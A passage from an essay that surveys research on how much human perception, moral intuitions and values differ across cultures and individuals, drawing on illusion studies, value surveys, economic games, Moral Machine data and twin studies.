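Other researchers had scanned natural scenes with a laser to record how far away everything was. Lines that appeared to the eye with outward fins tended to come from longer objects than lines that appeared with arrowheads. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference. So if visual experience causes the illusion, people could get that experience from hills and trees. Amir and Firestone also cited people who were born blind and saw the illusion after surgery gave them sight.

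Amir and Firestone found the older evidence from different cultures much less consistent than its reputation suggests. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the illusion was weaker for the Toda, herders in southern India, than for English people. But it was stronger for the Uralis and Sholagas, who lived in the Indian jungle, than for the English, which is the opposite of what the carpentry theory predicts. They also criticised how Segall and colleagues, among others, had analysed their data. A more recent experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, compared people from similar economic backgrounds and found that literacy had no effect on 22 illusions, including this one.

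The evidence from animals and touch counts strongly against the claim that culture creates the illusion. We can infer less from it about whether surroundings can make the illusion somewhat stronger or weaker, and only better measurements in more societies can settle that.

### Circles or rectangles

New evidence for cultural differences in vision appeared in the same year. The Coffer illusion is a drawing that most Western viewers see as rows of sunken rectangular panels. With some effort, they can also find 16 circles between the panels. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97 per cent of participants from Britain and the United States saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first.

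In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared how British and American participants, people in a growing Namibian town and people in rural villages saw several visual illusions. They reported profound differences, including in the café wall illusion, where staggered rows of dark and light tiles make straight lines look slanted. They argued that these results count against Amir and Firestone's view that culture has only a limited role in perception.

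The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. The Müller-Lyer illusion is an error about length that persists even after people measure the lines. The Coffer drawing contains both shapes, and the experiment recorded which one people noticed first, if they noticed both. Experience could strongly affect which of two correct interpretations people see first without causing an error that guppies also make. The café wall result is harder to explain this way, because the slant is an error too. The cause is uncertain in every case. Life in a Himba village differs from life in London in buildings, schooling, screens and practice at looking at drawings. Even so, a difference of 97 per cent against 4 per cent or less is about as large as differences between human groups get, in something most people would have assumed everyone saw alike.

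### Many Labs 2

Illusions became famous partly because their results were striking, so they may mislead us about how much psychological findings vary in general. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and colleagues tested a broader set of effects by repeating 28 published experiments with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the findings replicated. Results varied much more between experiments than between samples. Effects that failed to replicate mostly failed everywhere, and strong effects tended to appear everywhere. For 17 of the findings, the samples differed no more than chance would explain. They also found little difference between more and less WEIRD countries.

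This is good evidence that a failed experiment usually can't be explained by the participants' culture. It is weaker evidence that humans are alike, because most participants everywhere were university students or internet users, and students in large non-Western cities may also be educated and fairly rich. In 2024 Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, including Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, showed that the samples covered little cultural variation, so the project had a low chance of detecting cultural differences. When they reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the conclusions hardly changed.

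Many Labs 2 also measured how similar experimental effects were across countries. In a typical experiment, researchers give two groups slightly different versions of a question and measure the gap between their answers. Two countries can show the same gap even if people in one give much higher answers to both versions.

### Reading emotions from faces

The psychologist Paul Ekman made the best-known case for a universal trait in human psychology. In the late 1960s, he and Wallace Friesen studied 189 adults and 130 children among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea who had had very little contact with outsiders. They told each person a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked which of two or three photographs showed the facial expression that fit the story. Most people picked the face that Westerners would pick, although adults often failed to tell fear from surprise.

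Later critics argued that the method made agreement too easy, because someone choosing between three photographs can reject the two that clearly don't fit. In 2014 Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Himba participants to sort photographs of faces into piles by what the people were feeling. The participants put smiling faces together and neutral faces together, but their other piles did not match the Western categories of anger, sadness and disgust. They also tended to describe what the faces were doing, such as laughing or looking. In 2016 Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful.

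How people read posed photographs doesn't tell us what their faces do in everyday life. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues (2019), concluded that people scowl only about a third of the time when they are angry, much less than Ekman's theory implies, and that they also scowl when concentrating. But Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) found much more regularity when they used a neural network to identify 16 facial expressions in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They checked which expressions went with which situations, such as weddings, fireworks or sport, and found that about 70 per cent of the pattern was the same across 12 world regions. The network had learned its categories from raters only in India, so the result shows that similar faces occur in similar situations, but not that people everywhere read the same feelings into them.

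Together, the studies support a tendency in all humans to link particular emotions with particular facial expressions, though culture and circumstances modify it a great deal. They do not support a fixed code in which each emotion has its own expression. When a Trobriander and a Spaniard see the same gasp, one may prepare for a fight while the other comforts the person.

### Philosophical intuitions

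Philosophers often test a theory by asking what we would say about an imaginary case. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich tested whether people give the same answer. In one case, Bob believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that the Buick was stolen and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. His belief is well supported, but it is true only by luck. Among American students, 26 per cent of those with a Western background said that Bob really knew that Jill drove an American car, compared with 57 per cent of those with an East Asian background.

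The second group had only 23 people, and several later studies did not find the difference. In 2017 a team led by Edouard Machery, which included Stich, tested similar stories in 23 countries and 17 languages. In nearly all of them, most people denied that such lucky beliefs were knowledge. A finding about names has held up better. Machery and colleagues reported in 2004 that Americans and Hong Kong students tended to disagree about whom a name refers to when everything the speaker believes about that person is true of someone else. Later studies have mostly found the same difference, though it is moderate and both answers are common in both places.

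Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who helped start this kind of research, argued in 2019 that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups. One of his examples was an effect he had discovered. In the experiment, a company chairman approves a plan to make money and says he doesn't care that it will also harm the environment. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. If the plan will instead help the environment, and he cares just as little, most people say he did not help it intentionally. Many Labs 2 repeated the experiment and found a larger gap between the two cases than Knobe had.

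Stich and Machery replied that Knobe had badly misrepresented the research, and reviewed many studies that did find differences between groups. Knobe answered that even in those studies, the same patterns appeared within each group. They were partly talking about different quantities. Suppose that in one country 80 per cent of people call the harm intentional and 40 per cent call the help intentional, while in another the figures are 45 and 5 per cent. Knobe could point out that the gap is 40 points in both countries. Stich and Machery could point out that most people in the first country would say the chairman caused the harm intentionally, while most people in the second would not. The shared gap may matter more to a psychologist studying how the mind works, but the majority's verdict matters more to the person being judged.

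### What counts as the same trait

The anthropologist Donald Brown made the broadest case for similarity in *Human Universals* (1991). He collected traits that ethnographers had found in every society they knew, and later published a list of hundreds, including gossip, jokes, music, marriage, mourning, taboos, tickling, and telling right from wrong. The list is good evidence against the idea that culture can make people into anything. It also supports the view that human minds vary little compared with all possible minds, because a randomly designed mind would have no reason to gossip or mourn.

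Its weakness is that the entries are very general. Marriage is universal only if the word covers unions of one man with one woman, one man with several women, and one woman with several men, whether arranged by parents or chosen by the couple. Every society distinguishes right from wrong, but one can judge an act right that another judges wrong. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had made this objection in the 1960s, arguing that calling religion universal means little unless the word is specific enough to identify something all religions share. Almost any trait can count as universal or not, depending on how generally it is described.

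Some universals also have causes outside the brain. Brown accepted that a practice can be universal because it is ancient and useful and has spread from one people to another. So a trait on his list may not be part of the inherited design that Tooby and Cosmides described.

### How the choice of measure affects the answer

Similar problems arise when researchers use numbers. In *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2025), the philosopher Ingo Brigandt contrasted research that looks for a difference between two groups with research that records how individuals vary. He criticised the first kind for turning averages into types. Cross-cultural studies, for example, often describe East Asians as holistic thinkers, who attend to context, and Westerners as analytic thinkers, who attend to separate objects. But each style consists of several traits, and a person may have some from both.

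His main example was sex differences. The neuroscientist Daphna Joel has argued that most people's brains are mosaics, with some features that are more common in women and some that are more common in men. Her critics replied that a computer can still guess a person's sex fairly reliably from many brain features at once. A simple calculation shows that both claims can be true. Imagine two groups that differ on 20 unrelated traits, with averages half a standard deviation apart on each:

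| What the researcher measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct guesses of someone's group from one trait | 60% |
| Correct guesses from all 20 traits | 87% |
| Traits on which a typical person is closer to their own group's average | 12 of 20 |
| People who are closer to their own group's average on all 20 | about 1 in 29,000 |

A researcher could make the groups look like two kinds of people by reporting only the second row, or make the groups seem hardly to matter by reporting only the last. Brigandt advises measuring many traits in the same people and reporting how they combine, using several ways of grouping people instead of one. This would also test narrowness in dimension. Describing a person takes 20 numbers if the traits are unrelated, as in the table, but only a few if most of them rise and fall together.

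Brigandt did not always apply the same scrutiny to the evidence for diversity. He cited the Müller-Lyer illusion as a particularly striking case of cultural variation without mentioning the objections that Amir and Firestone had raised.

### Different methods and different results

Many of the most dramatic-sounding differences are in how people do a task. Most people with aphantasia can mentally rotate an object without picturing it, and people with little inner speech can keep track of what to do next without telling themselves. Brigandt mentions a study in which native speakers of Chinese and English used different brain regions to do the same arithmetic. Preferring compass directions to left and right is also a difference in method, as long as the task has one right answer.

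Other differences change the outcome. People with aphantasia remember less of their own lives, and people with little inner speech remember fewer words unless they talk aloud. Imagery can also affect feeling. Monzel and colleagues cite a study in which people with aphantasia showed little or no bodily sign of fear when they read frightening stories. Wright and colleagues cite another that linked weak imagery to fewer intrusive memories after trauma. The outcome also differs when people see different shapes first, read a gasping face differently or disagree about whom a name refers to, although most of these differences would rarely matter much in daily life.

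In the tasks where people reach the same result by different methods, they can tell when an answer is wrong. Someone who is bad at mentally rotating objects finds that the furniture doesn't fit, and can try other methods until it does. This feedback makes people's conclusions more alike than their minds, and it would also make an artificial mind's conclusions more like ours, even if it worked in a completely different way. The effect is much weaker where no fact can reveal a mistake. For example, Alexander and his housemate could have lived together for years without either discovering whether quiet mattered more than tidiness.

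## How much values differ between cultures

If no fact can show people that their values are mistaken, societies that lived apart for centuries may have come to want very different things. Researchers have looked for such differences using questionnaires, old ethnographies, games played for real money and moral dilemmas posed online. Their results are mainly evidence about narrowness in consequence. Some studies found strong agreement, and others found societies that gave opposite answers to the same question.

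### A ranking that most countries share

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed one of the most widely used questionnaires on values. People rate each of 56 values, such as honesty, wealth and an exciting life, as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz sorted the values into ten types, including benevolence (caring for the people one deals with often), universalism (caring for all people and for nature), self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and power (status and control over people and resources).

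Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared value ratings from 63 countries. They had roughly representative samples of adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 and about 19,000 students in 54. In all three groups, benevolence ranked first on average and power last. Self-direction and universalism were close behind benevolence, while tradition and stimulation were near the bottom. The correlation between one country's ratings and the average of the others was typically about 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 already ranked values as adults do, although its 3,088 participants came only from four European countries, the United States and New Zealand.

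Like Brown's list of human universals, the shared ranking supports narrowness by comparison. People might say they value benevolence without acting on it. Schwartz and Bardi answered that questionnaire ratings correlate with behaviour, including voting, purchases and cooperation. This shows that people who rate a value higher than other people do tend to act on it more, but not that people in general act on benevolence more than on the desire for power.

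The clearest exceptions came from Africa. Teachers and students in the black African samples put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi suggested that obedience matters more in large households and that there is less room for independence. Households in these African countries averaged more than ten people. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not separate all ten types of value, so the questionnaire may have worked badly there. But careless or confused answers can't fully explain the African results, because the African samples agreed closely with one another.

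A correlation of 0.9 also leaves room for large differences. American students ranked hedonism third and universalism seventh, the reverse of the average student sample. Their ratings still had a correlation of 0.89 with the average because they agreed with other students about the highest and lowest values. Singapore's teachers also had a correlation of 0.89, but they rated self-direction about 1.5 standard deviations below the norm for teachers and security more than one above it, measured against the spread of national averages.

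Translation is another difficulty. Researchers checked the questionnaire's 39 language versions by translating them back into the original language. They also left 11 of the 56 values out of the scores, including true friendship, mature love, a spiritual life and meaning in life, because people in different countries understood them differently. This made the comparison fairer, but the ranking covers only values that translate well, so it cannot show whether cultures disagree most about the others.

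People use rating scales differently too. Some tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content, a habit called acquiescence. Schwartz and Bardi corrected for such habits by shifting each sample's ratings so that they averaged about 4. The correction also removes any real difference in how strongly people hold their values overall. Strack and Dobewall instead used a European survey in 33 countries to separate acquiescence from two underlying dimensions of value. They were following up earlier evidence that Schwartz's model of how values relate to one another fits less well in less developed societies.

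### How much of the variation lies between countries

A ranking of national averages does not show how much people within a country disagree. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) examined this using three surveys, of 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries, and concluded that the agreement was not explained by habits in how people answer surveys. Only conformity values seemed to measure differences between cultures well. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) take these results to mean that a person's country accounts, on average, for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variance in value ratings.

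To see what such a percentage means, suppose people in two equally large countries rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. The mean is 5.5 in the first country and 4.5 in the second, and the standard deviation is 2 in each. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is the standard deviation squared, so it is 2² = 4 within each country. Each country's mean is 0.5 away from the combined mean of 5, so the variance between countries is 0.5² = 0.25. The total variance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and the share between countries is 0.25 ÷ 4.25, or about 6 per cent.

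If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first country rates tradition higher than a random person from the second only 64 per cent of the time. But now suppose each country votes on whether to keep a traditional law, and everyone who rates tradition above 5 votes to keep it. The law wins 60 per cent of the vote in the first country and only 40 per cent in the second. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps between the averages:

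| Gap between the two averages | Share of variance between countries | Overlap between the countries' ratings | Votes for the law in each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1% | 92% | 54% and 46% |
| 1 point | 6% | 80% | 60% and 40% |
| 1.6 points | 14% | 69% | 66% and 34% |
| 4 points | 50% | 32% | 84% and 16% |

Differences between countries can therefore account for very little of the variance and still decide the outcome of a vote. The percentage is also too low whenever the ratings contain random error, because people who tick the wrong box or answer differently on different days add to the variation inside countries. If such error made up half the variance inside the two countries, the true share between them would be 11 per cent instead of 6.

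Overlap is a more intuitive measure than variance. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2018) used it to compare World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 subjects, including Schwartz's ten types of value, trust and moral attitudes. The answers from any two countries overlapped by 84 per cent on average, less than those from women and men (97 per cent) or from people with different incomes (96 per cent).

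On a few subjects, the answers from some countries overlap far less than average, and sometimes hardly at all. In one group of questions, people rated how justifiable things such as homosexuality and abortion are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The average was 1.6 in Pakistan and 6.7 in the Netherlands, and in the most extreme comparison the answers from two countries overlapped by only 6 per cent. In the model behind the table, an overlap that small would mean that nearly 80 per cent of the variance is between the countries. For violence, such as a man beating his wife, the average rating was below 2 in 28 countries but 4.5 in Rwanda. These differences are the largest among thousands of comparisons, so they are not typical, but they concern sex, marriage and violence in the home, which are among the things people most want the law to get right.

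Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) combined answers to many World Values Survey questions from 80 countries into a single measure of cultural distance. Using a method from population genetics, they calculated how much of the variation in two countries' answers was between the countries rather than within them. Canada and Australia were close to the United States, and Egypt, Jordan and Yemen were far from it. Regions of the United States differed very little from one another by comparison.

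Adrian Bell and colleagues had already used the same idea in 2009 to compare culture with genes. They found that differences between neighbouring countries accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in survey answers, but only about half of 1 per cent of genetic variation. So cultural differences between neighbours are small compared with the differences inside each country, but more than ten times as large as the genetic ones. Any such figure for culture depends on the survey questions. If the survey asked more about abortion and less about the importance of family, the measured differences between many countries would be larger.

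Witte et al. (2020) argue that an average of individual preferences cannot measure a culture's values. A society also has laws, customs and expectations, which can press people to act in ways that few of them privately favour. So two countries whose citizens have similar private values might still treat a disobedient daughter or a heretic very differently.

### Cooperation in 60 societies

Questionnaires mostly reach people who live in modern states and have been to school. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) instead used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies around the world to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed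 resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

The team read 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and found 962 cases in which a text showed how people judged one of the seven. The judgement was favourable in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, a Pacific island group, where people admired stealing openly because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. According to other texts, the same islanders approved of respecting property.

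The typical society had evidence for only four or five of the seven. Respect for property appeared in 90 per cent of societies, and fair division of disputed resources in 15 per cent. These gaps are weak evidence that a rule was absent, since an anthropologist may not have written about a rule that people had. More than half of the sources were published before 1970, and some were centuries old, so they also reflect what earlier outsiders thought worth recording.

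The score of 961 to 1 is less impressive than it looks because of how the paragraphs were coded. Merely mentioning "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, and such phrases already imply approval. Two authors coded all the paragraphs. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the ones they had judged relevant. This coder's first answers agreed moderately with theirs overall but poorly on fairness, mainly because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing as fair division. The three then resolved all their disagreements through discussion. However, they had only disagreed about whether a paragraph showed approval at all, never about whether it showed approval or disapproval. So different coders might have found fewer cases, but probably not many more exceptions.

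The breadth of the seven categories is a more serious limitation. Helping family includes avenging a relative's death, and helping one's group includes going to war for it. Two societies that praise loyalty in war therefore count as agreeing, even if they are at war with each other. Under the theory, people can also condemn cooperation that undermines some larger cooperation, as when thieves help one another rob a bank. Societies may disagree about which cooperation should come first, for example about whether a man owes more to his clan or to the state.

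In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They compiled a list of words for each of the seven kinds of behaviour, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "birthright" for property, and counted those words in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. Most of the seven kinds appeared in most societies. Region accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in how often the words for any one kind appeared.

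Counting words is a crude way to find moral judgements. Alfano and colleagues checked the word-counting program against paragraphs that people had already coded. Of the 579 paragraphs it picked out as expressing family values, the human coders had found family values in only 110. The study's results are good evidence that anthropologists have written about similar moral subjects all over the world, but much weaker evidence that the people they described made similar judgements about those subjects.

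Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found several apparent exceptions. According to one source, Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and saw successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Another source describes stealing an enemy's cattle as a matter of pride among the Bedouin. The !Kung San of southern Africa admired healers and did not value fighting. Alfano and colleagues interpreted these cases as conflicts between the seven values, in which courage, for instance, outweighed property. That is plausible for the thefts, but two societies that both value courage and property still disagree about theft if one admires a daring thief and the other punishes him.

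### Dividing money

Joseph Henrich, who later helped coin the term WEIRD, led a project that measured what people did when their choices cost them money. In 2005 he and his colleagues reported on ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In this game, one player receives a sum of money, often a day's wages or more, and offers part of it to an anonymous person from the same community. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

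Selfishness alone could not explain how people played in any of the 15 societies. But average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to almost 60 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrialised countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer, while some of the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half the money. Henrich and colleagues suggested that they refused because accepting a large gift there obliges the receiver to the giver.

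Offers tended to be higher in societies that traded more in markets and where people gained more from working together. No Lamalera family can catch a whale alone, for example, and the crews divide the meat by detailed rules. *Market exposure and human morality* found a related pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. The stories of groups that had money and traded with other communities gave more prominence to trust, helpful behaviour and moral rules that apply to everyone. Enke offers tentative evidence that markets caused part of this, though trust could also have led to trade, since people who trust strangers find it easier to trade.

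The samples in the 15 societies were small, often a few dozen pairs of players, and people may have understood the game by comparing it with something familiar. Orma herders in Kenya recognised a related game, in which players contribute to a common pot, as *harambee*, the Kenyan custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. If the Machiguenga thought it was just luck who got the money in the ultimatum game, a low offer may have seemed fair to them. The games therefore show that people from different societies treat strangers differently when they face the same choice, but not which society is most generous in general.

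### Accidents and intentions

Western courts treat killing someone by accident as much less serious than killing them on purpose. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) tested whether people elsewhere also see intentions as central to blame. They interviewed 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale. The other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine. Participants heard stories about stealing, hitting someone, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo, and judged how bad each action was. In one story, a man takes someone else's bag at a market, either knowingly or because he thinks it is his own.

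Participants in all ten societies took intentions or excuses into account, but to very different degrees. Whether the man had acted on purpose mattered a great deal in Los Angeles but made almost no difference on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Hadza participants in Tanzania and Himba participants in Namibia judged poisoning the water to be about equally bad whether or not it was deliberate, perhaps because it could kill so many people.

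Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) went back to Yasawa to find out why. People there generally avoid speculating about what others are thinking, and they judged accidents that did harm more severely than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers had some participants think about thoughts before hearing the stories, those participants judged the failed attempts more severely, as Americans do. Evidently Yasawans can weigh intentions, but custom discourages them from doing so. This fits the idea that people share the same mental capacities and cultures differ in how they use them, but the difference has serious consequences for someone who has accidentally injured a neighbour.

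### Whose life to save

The largest study of moral choices across cultures used the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that people in 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million such choices. The strongest preferences worldwide were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

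The strength of these preferences varied between countries. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People in individualistic countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger number. In countries with greater economic inequality, people more often chose to save a high-status person, such as an executive, over a homeless person.

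The visitors had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the results may understate how much whole populations differ. The website also made people favor one side, so the figures show which way people lean when they have to discriminate, including some who would rather not. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let participants say that the car should treat both sides equally, most said so for differences such as sex and social status.

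Awad and colleagues published a second study in 2020, with 70,000 participants in 42 countries. It used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, someone can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the other track loops back towards the five, and only the one person's body will stop the trolley. In the third, someone can stop it by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Overall, 81 per cent approved of sacrificing one person to save five in the first version, 72 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third.

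Participants in every country approved most of pulling the lever in the first version and least of pushing the man. But the level of approval differed substantially between countries, and tended to be lower where people find it hard to replace their friends and associates, as in many East Asian countries. Awad and colleagues suggested that when relationships are hard to replace, people avoid looking like someone who would sacrifice a companion. The dispute between Knobe and his critics about philosophical intuitions also involved a pattern that was the same across countries even though the verdicts differed. A hospital or an army that followed the majority view in its own country would sometimes have to let people die whom it would save if it followed the majority view in another.

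### Values that have grown further apart

Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries and found that national values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. Many scholars had expected national differences to fade as countries became richer and more connected. Values about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality is acceptable, diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Over the same period, geographic neighbours came to resemble each other more than distant countries did.

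Values do not always move in the same direction across countries, so the gap between the West and other countries is not always a lag that might close later. For instance, Australians and Pakistanis once attached fairly similar importance to teaching children obedience, but it has since become less important to Australians and more important to Pakistanis. Comparisons over time are less exact because countries joined the survey in different years. Even after correcting for this, genes could not plausibly explain such changes, because forty years is less than two generations. Whatever keeps human values similar still allows a whole nation's values to change within a lifetime.

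### Shared values and different trade-offs

These two groups of studies contradict each other less than it seems, because their participants do different tasks. In Schwartz's questionnaire, people rate how important each value is, and they can rate honesty and loyalty equally high. In real choices, they often have to give up some of one to get more of the other. The management researcher Fons Trompenaars described such a case to managers in many countries. A friend is driving you through a town too fast and hits a pedestrian. You are the only witness, and your friend's lawyer says he will avoid serious consequences if you testify that he was driving at the legal speed. More than 90 per cent of managers in Switzerland, Canada and the United States said they would not lie for him, while most of those in Venezuela and South Korea said they would.

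Managers are not typical citizens, and they might not do what they say they would. Still, the example shows how much disagreement a shared ranking of values can hide. In Schwartz's system, honesty and loyalty are both part of benevolence, so two countries could put benevolence first, with identical scores, and still disagree about whether a good person lies in court. The ethnographies describe similar conflicts. According to one account that Alfano and colleagues quote, Montenegrins wanted blood feuds in their community to end but also deeply respected a clan that went on killing to protect its honour. Every society on Curry and colleagues' list could approve of all seven kinds of cooperation and still resolve such conflicts differently from the others.

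People who share an abstract value can also have different things in mind. In their article on how people put values into practice, Hanel and colleagues cite research finding that Turks value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but support equality between men and women less strongly. In their own experiments, the researchers asked students for examples of situations in which a value mattered. For protecting the environment, 62 per cent of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of Indians. When asked which value goes with living your own life and not following the crowd, 84 per cent of Brazilians chose self-discipline, while 83 per cent of British students chose freedom.

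Such large differences were rare. Students in Brazil and Britain both chose the value the researchers had expected for 86 of 137 examples, including many that came from the other country. The first study also found that students within each country thought of very different examples, which made it hard to detect differences between the countries. The abstract words seem to mean roughly the same thing in both places, even if they bring different actions to mind. A Brazilian and a Briton could probably understand each other's reasons for caring about freedom and still disagree about what a teenager should be free to do.

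Conduct can differ from survey answers in either direction, and is no easier to interpret. In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was transparent and contained its owner's email address. In almost every country, employees were more likely to email the owner if the wallet contained money, so most people's desire not to be a thief seems to have outweighed the temptation. But the share who emailed ranged from less than a quarter in China to more than 70 per cent in Switzerland. A Chinese team repeated the experiment in China and checked what happened to the wallets. Few employees emailed, as before, but most kept the wallet safe for the owner to collect.

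## How much values differ between individuals, and how deep the differences go

A person's country accounts for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variance in value ratings, so most of the variation is between people who live in the same country. Some of this variation is random error, and some may come from different beliefs about facts, since two people who want the same thing for its own sake (a terminal value) can disagree about the means to it (instrumental values). Whether the differences between human minds have large consequences therefore depends on how big the lasting differences in values are, and on whether they would remain if everyone were better informed.

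### What people give to strangers

In a dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. Players gave away about 28 per cent on average, but few gave close to that amount. About 36 per cent gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything.

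The situation explains part of this spread. In a survey of such experiments, Engelmann reports that giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Average giving rose to 52 per cent when players could see the recipients, who could also say something about themselves. A later reanalysis of Engel's data found that people also gave less if the rules allowed them to take money from the stranger. So someone who gives half in one experiment might give nothing in another, and a single game is a poor guide to how much that person cares about strangers.

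Psychologists get a steadier measure by asking for several choices. In one test, each choice offers three ways to divide points with another person, such as 480 each, 540 for you and 280 for them, or 480 for you and 80 for them. People who consistently choose the first kind of split are called prosocial, and those who choose the second are called individualists. The third gives the chooser 60 fewer points than the second and the other person 200 fewer, so it appeals only to someone who wants to be further ahead.

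Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, analysed the answers of 8,021 people, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. Among those who chose consistently enough to classify, 54 per cent were prosocial, 32 per cent were individualists and 14 per cent were competitors. A second test of the same people classed only 3 per cent as competitors, but just two of its six questions can distinguish someone who wants to be ahead from someone who just wants more points. The competitors trusted people less and expected fewer strangers to return a lost wallet. Their choices in the test can't be a defence against untrustworthy people, though, because the other person has no way to respond.

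The second test also gives each person a score in degrees. People who maximise their own payoff score about 10, and those who maximise the joint payoff score about 35. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, gave the test to Americans up to six times over four years, with real money at stake. The average score was 24, but the scores formed two large clusters, around 10 and 35.

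The correlation between people's scores four years apart was 0.58. This understates how stable people were, because the test isn't perfectly reliable even over a week, when the correlation was 0.79. Dividing 0.58 by 0.79 gives a rough estimate of 0.73 for the stability of the underlying trait. Frei and colleagues found that people were most consistent about whether to take the other person's interests into account at all. People varied more from year to year in how far they went, such as whether they shared equally or gave up more than they kept.

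People who differ this much can still have the same kind of concern for others. *The geometry of distributional preferences and a non-parametric identification approach* compared how people treated someone poorer than themselves with how they treated someone richer. Some were generous to both and others were spiteful to both, but 87 of the 92 people were at least as kind to the poorer person as to the richer one.

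### Twin studies of values and politics

Researchers can estimate how much genes contribute to such differences by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all of their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the correlation between twins' ratings of tradition is 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. The gap of 0.20 reflects half of the genetic effect, so the heritability is twice that, or 0.40. Growing up in the same home would explain the remaining 0.05 of the identical twins' similarity. The other 0.55 of the variance would come from experiences the twins did not share and from measurement error.

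Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, studied 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was 34 per cent for whether children preferred stability or change, and 49 per cent for whether they put concern for others above their own success and power. *Phenotypic, genetic, and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* studied 690 Australian twins and found genetic effects on all of Schwartz's ten types of value except achievement, with heritabilities from 11 to 38 per cent. It also cites earlier heritability estimates of around 50 per cent for religious interests and attitudes.

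Political attitudes are similar. In 2005 John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated that genes accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in how conservative American twins were, but only 14 per cent of the variation in which party they identified with. Upbringing mattered much more for party. Values are not unusual in being partly heritable, since the average heritability across 17,804 traits in virtually all published twin studies is 49 per cent.

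The method assumes that parents and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the estimates are too high. Random error in the answers makes the estimates too low. So does people's tendency to marry those who share their politics, because it makes fraternal twins more alike genetically.

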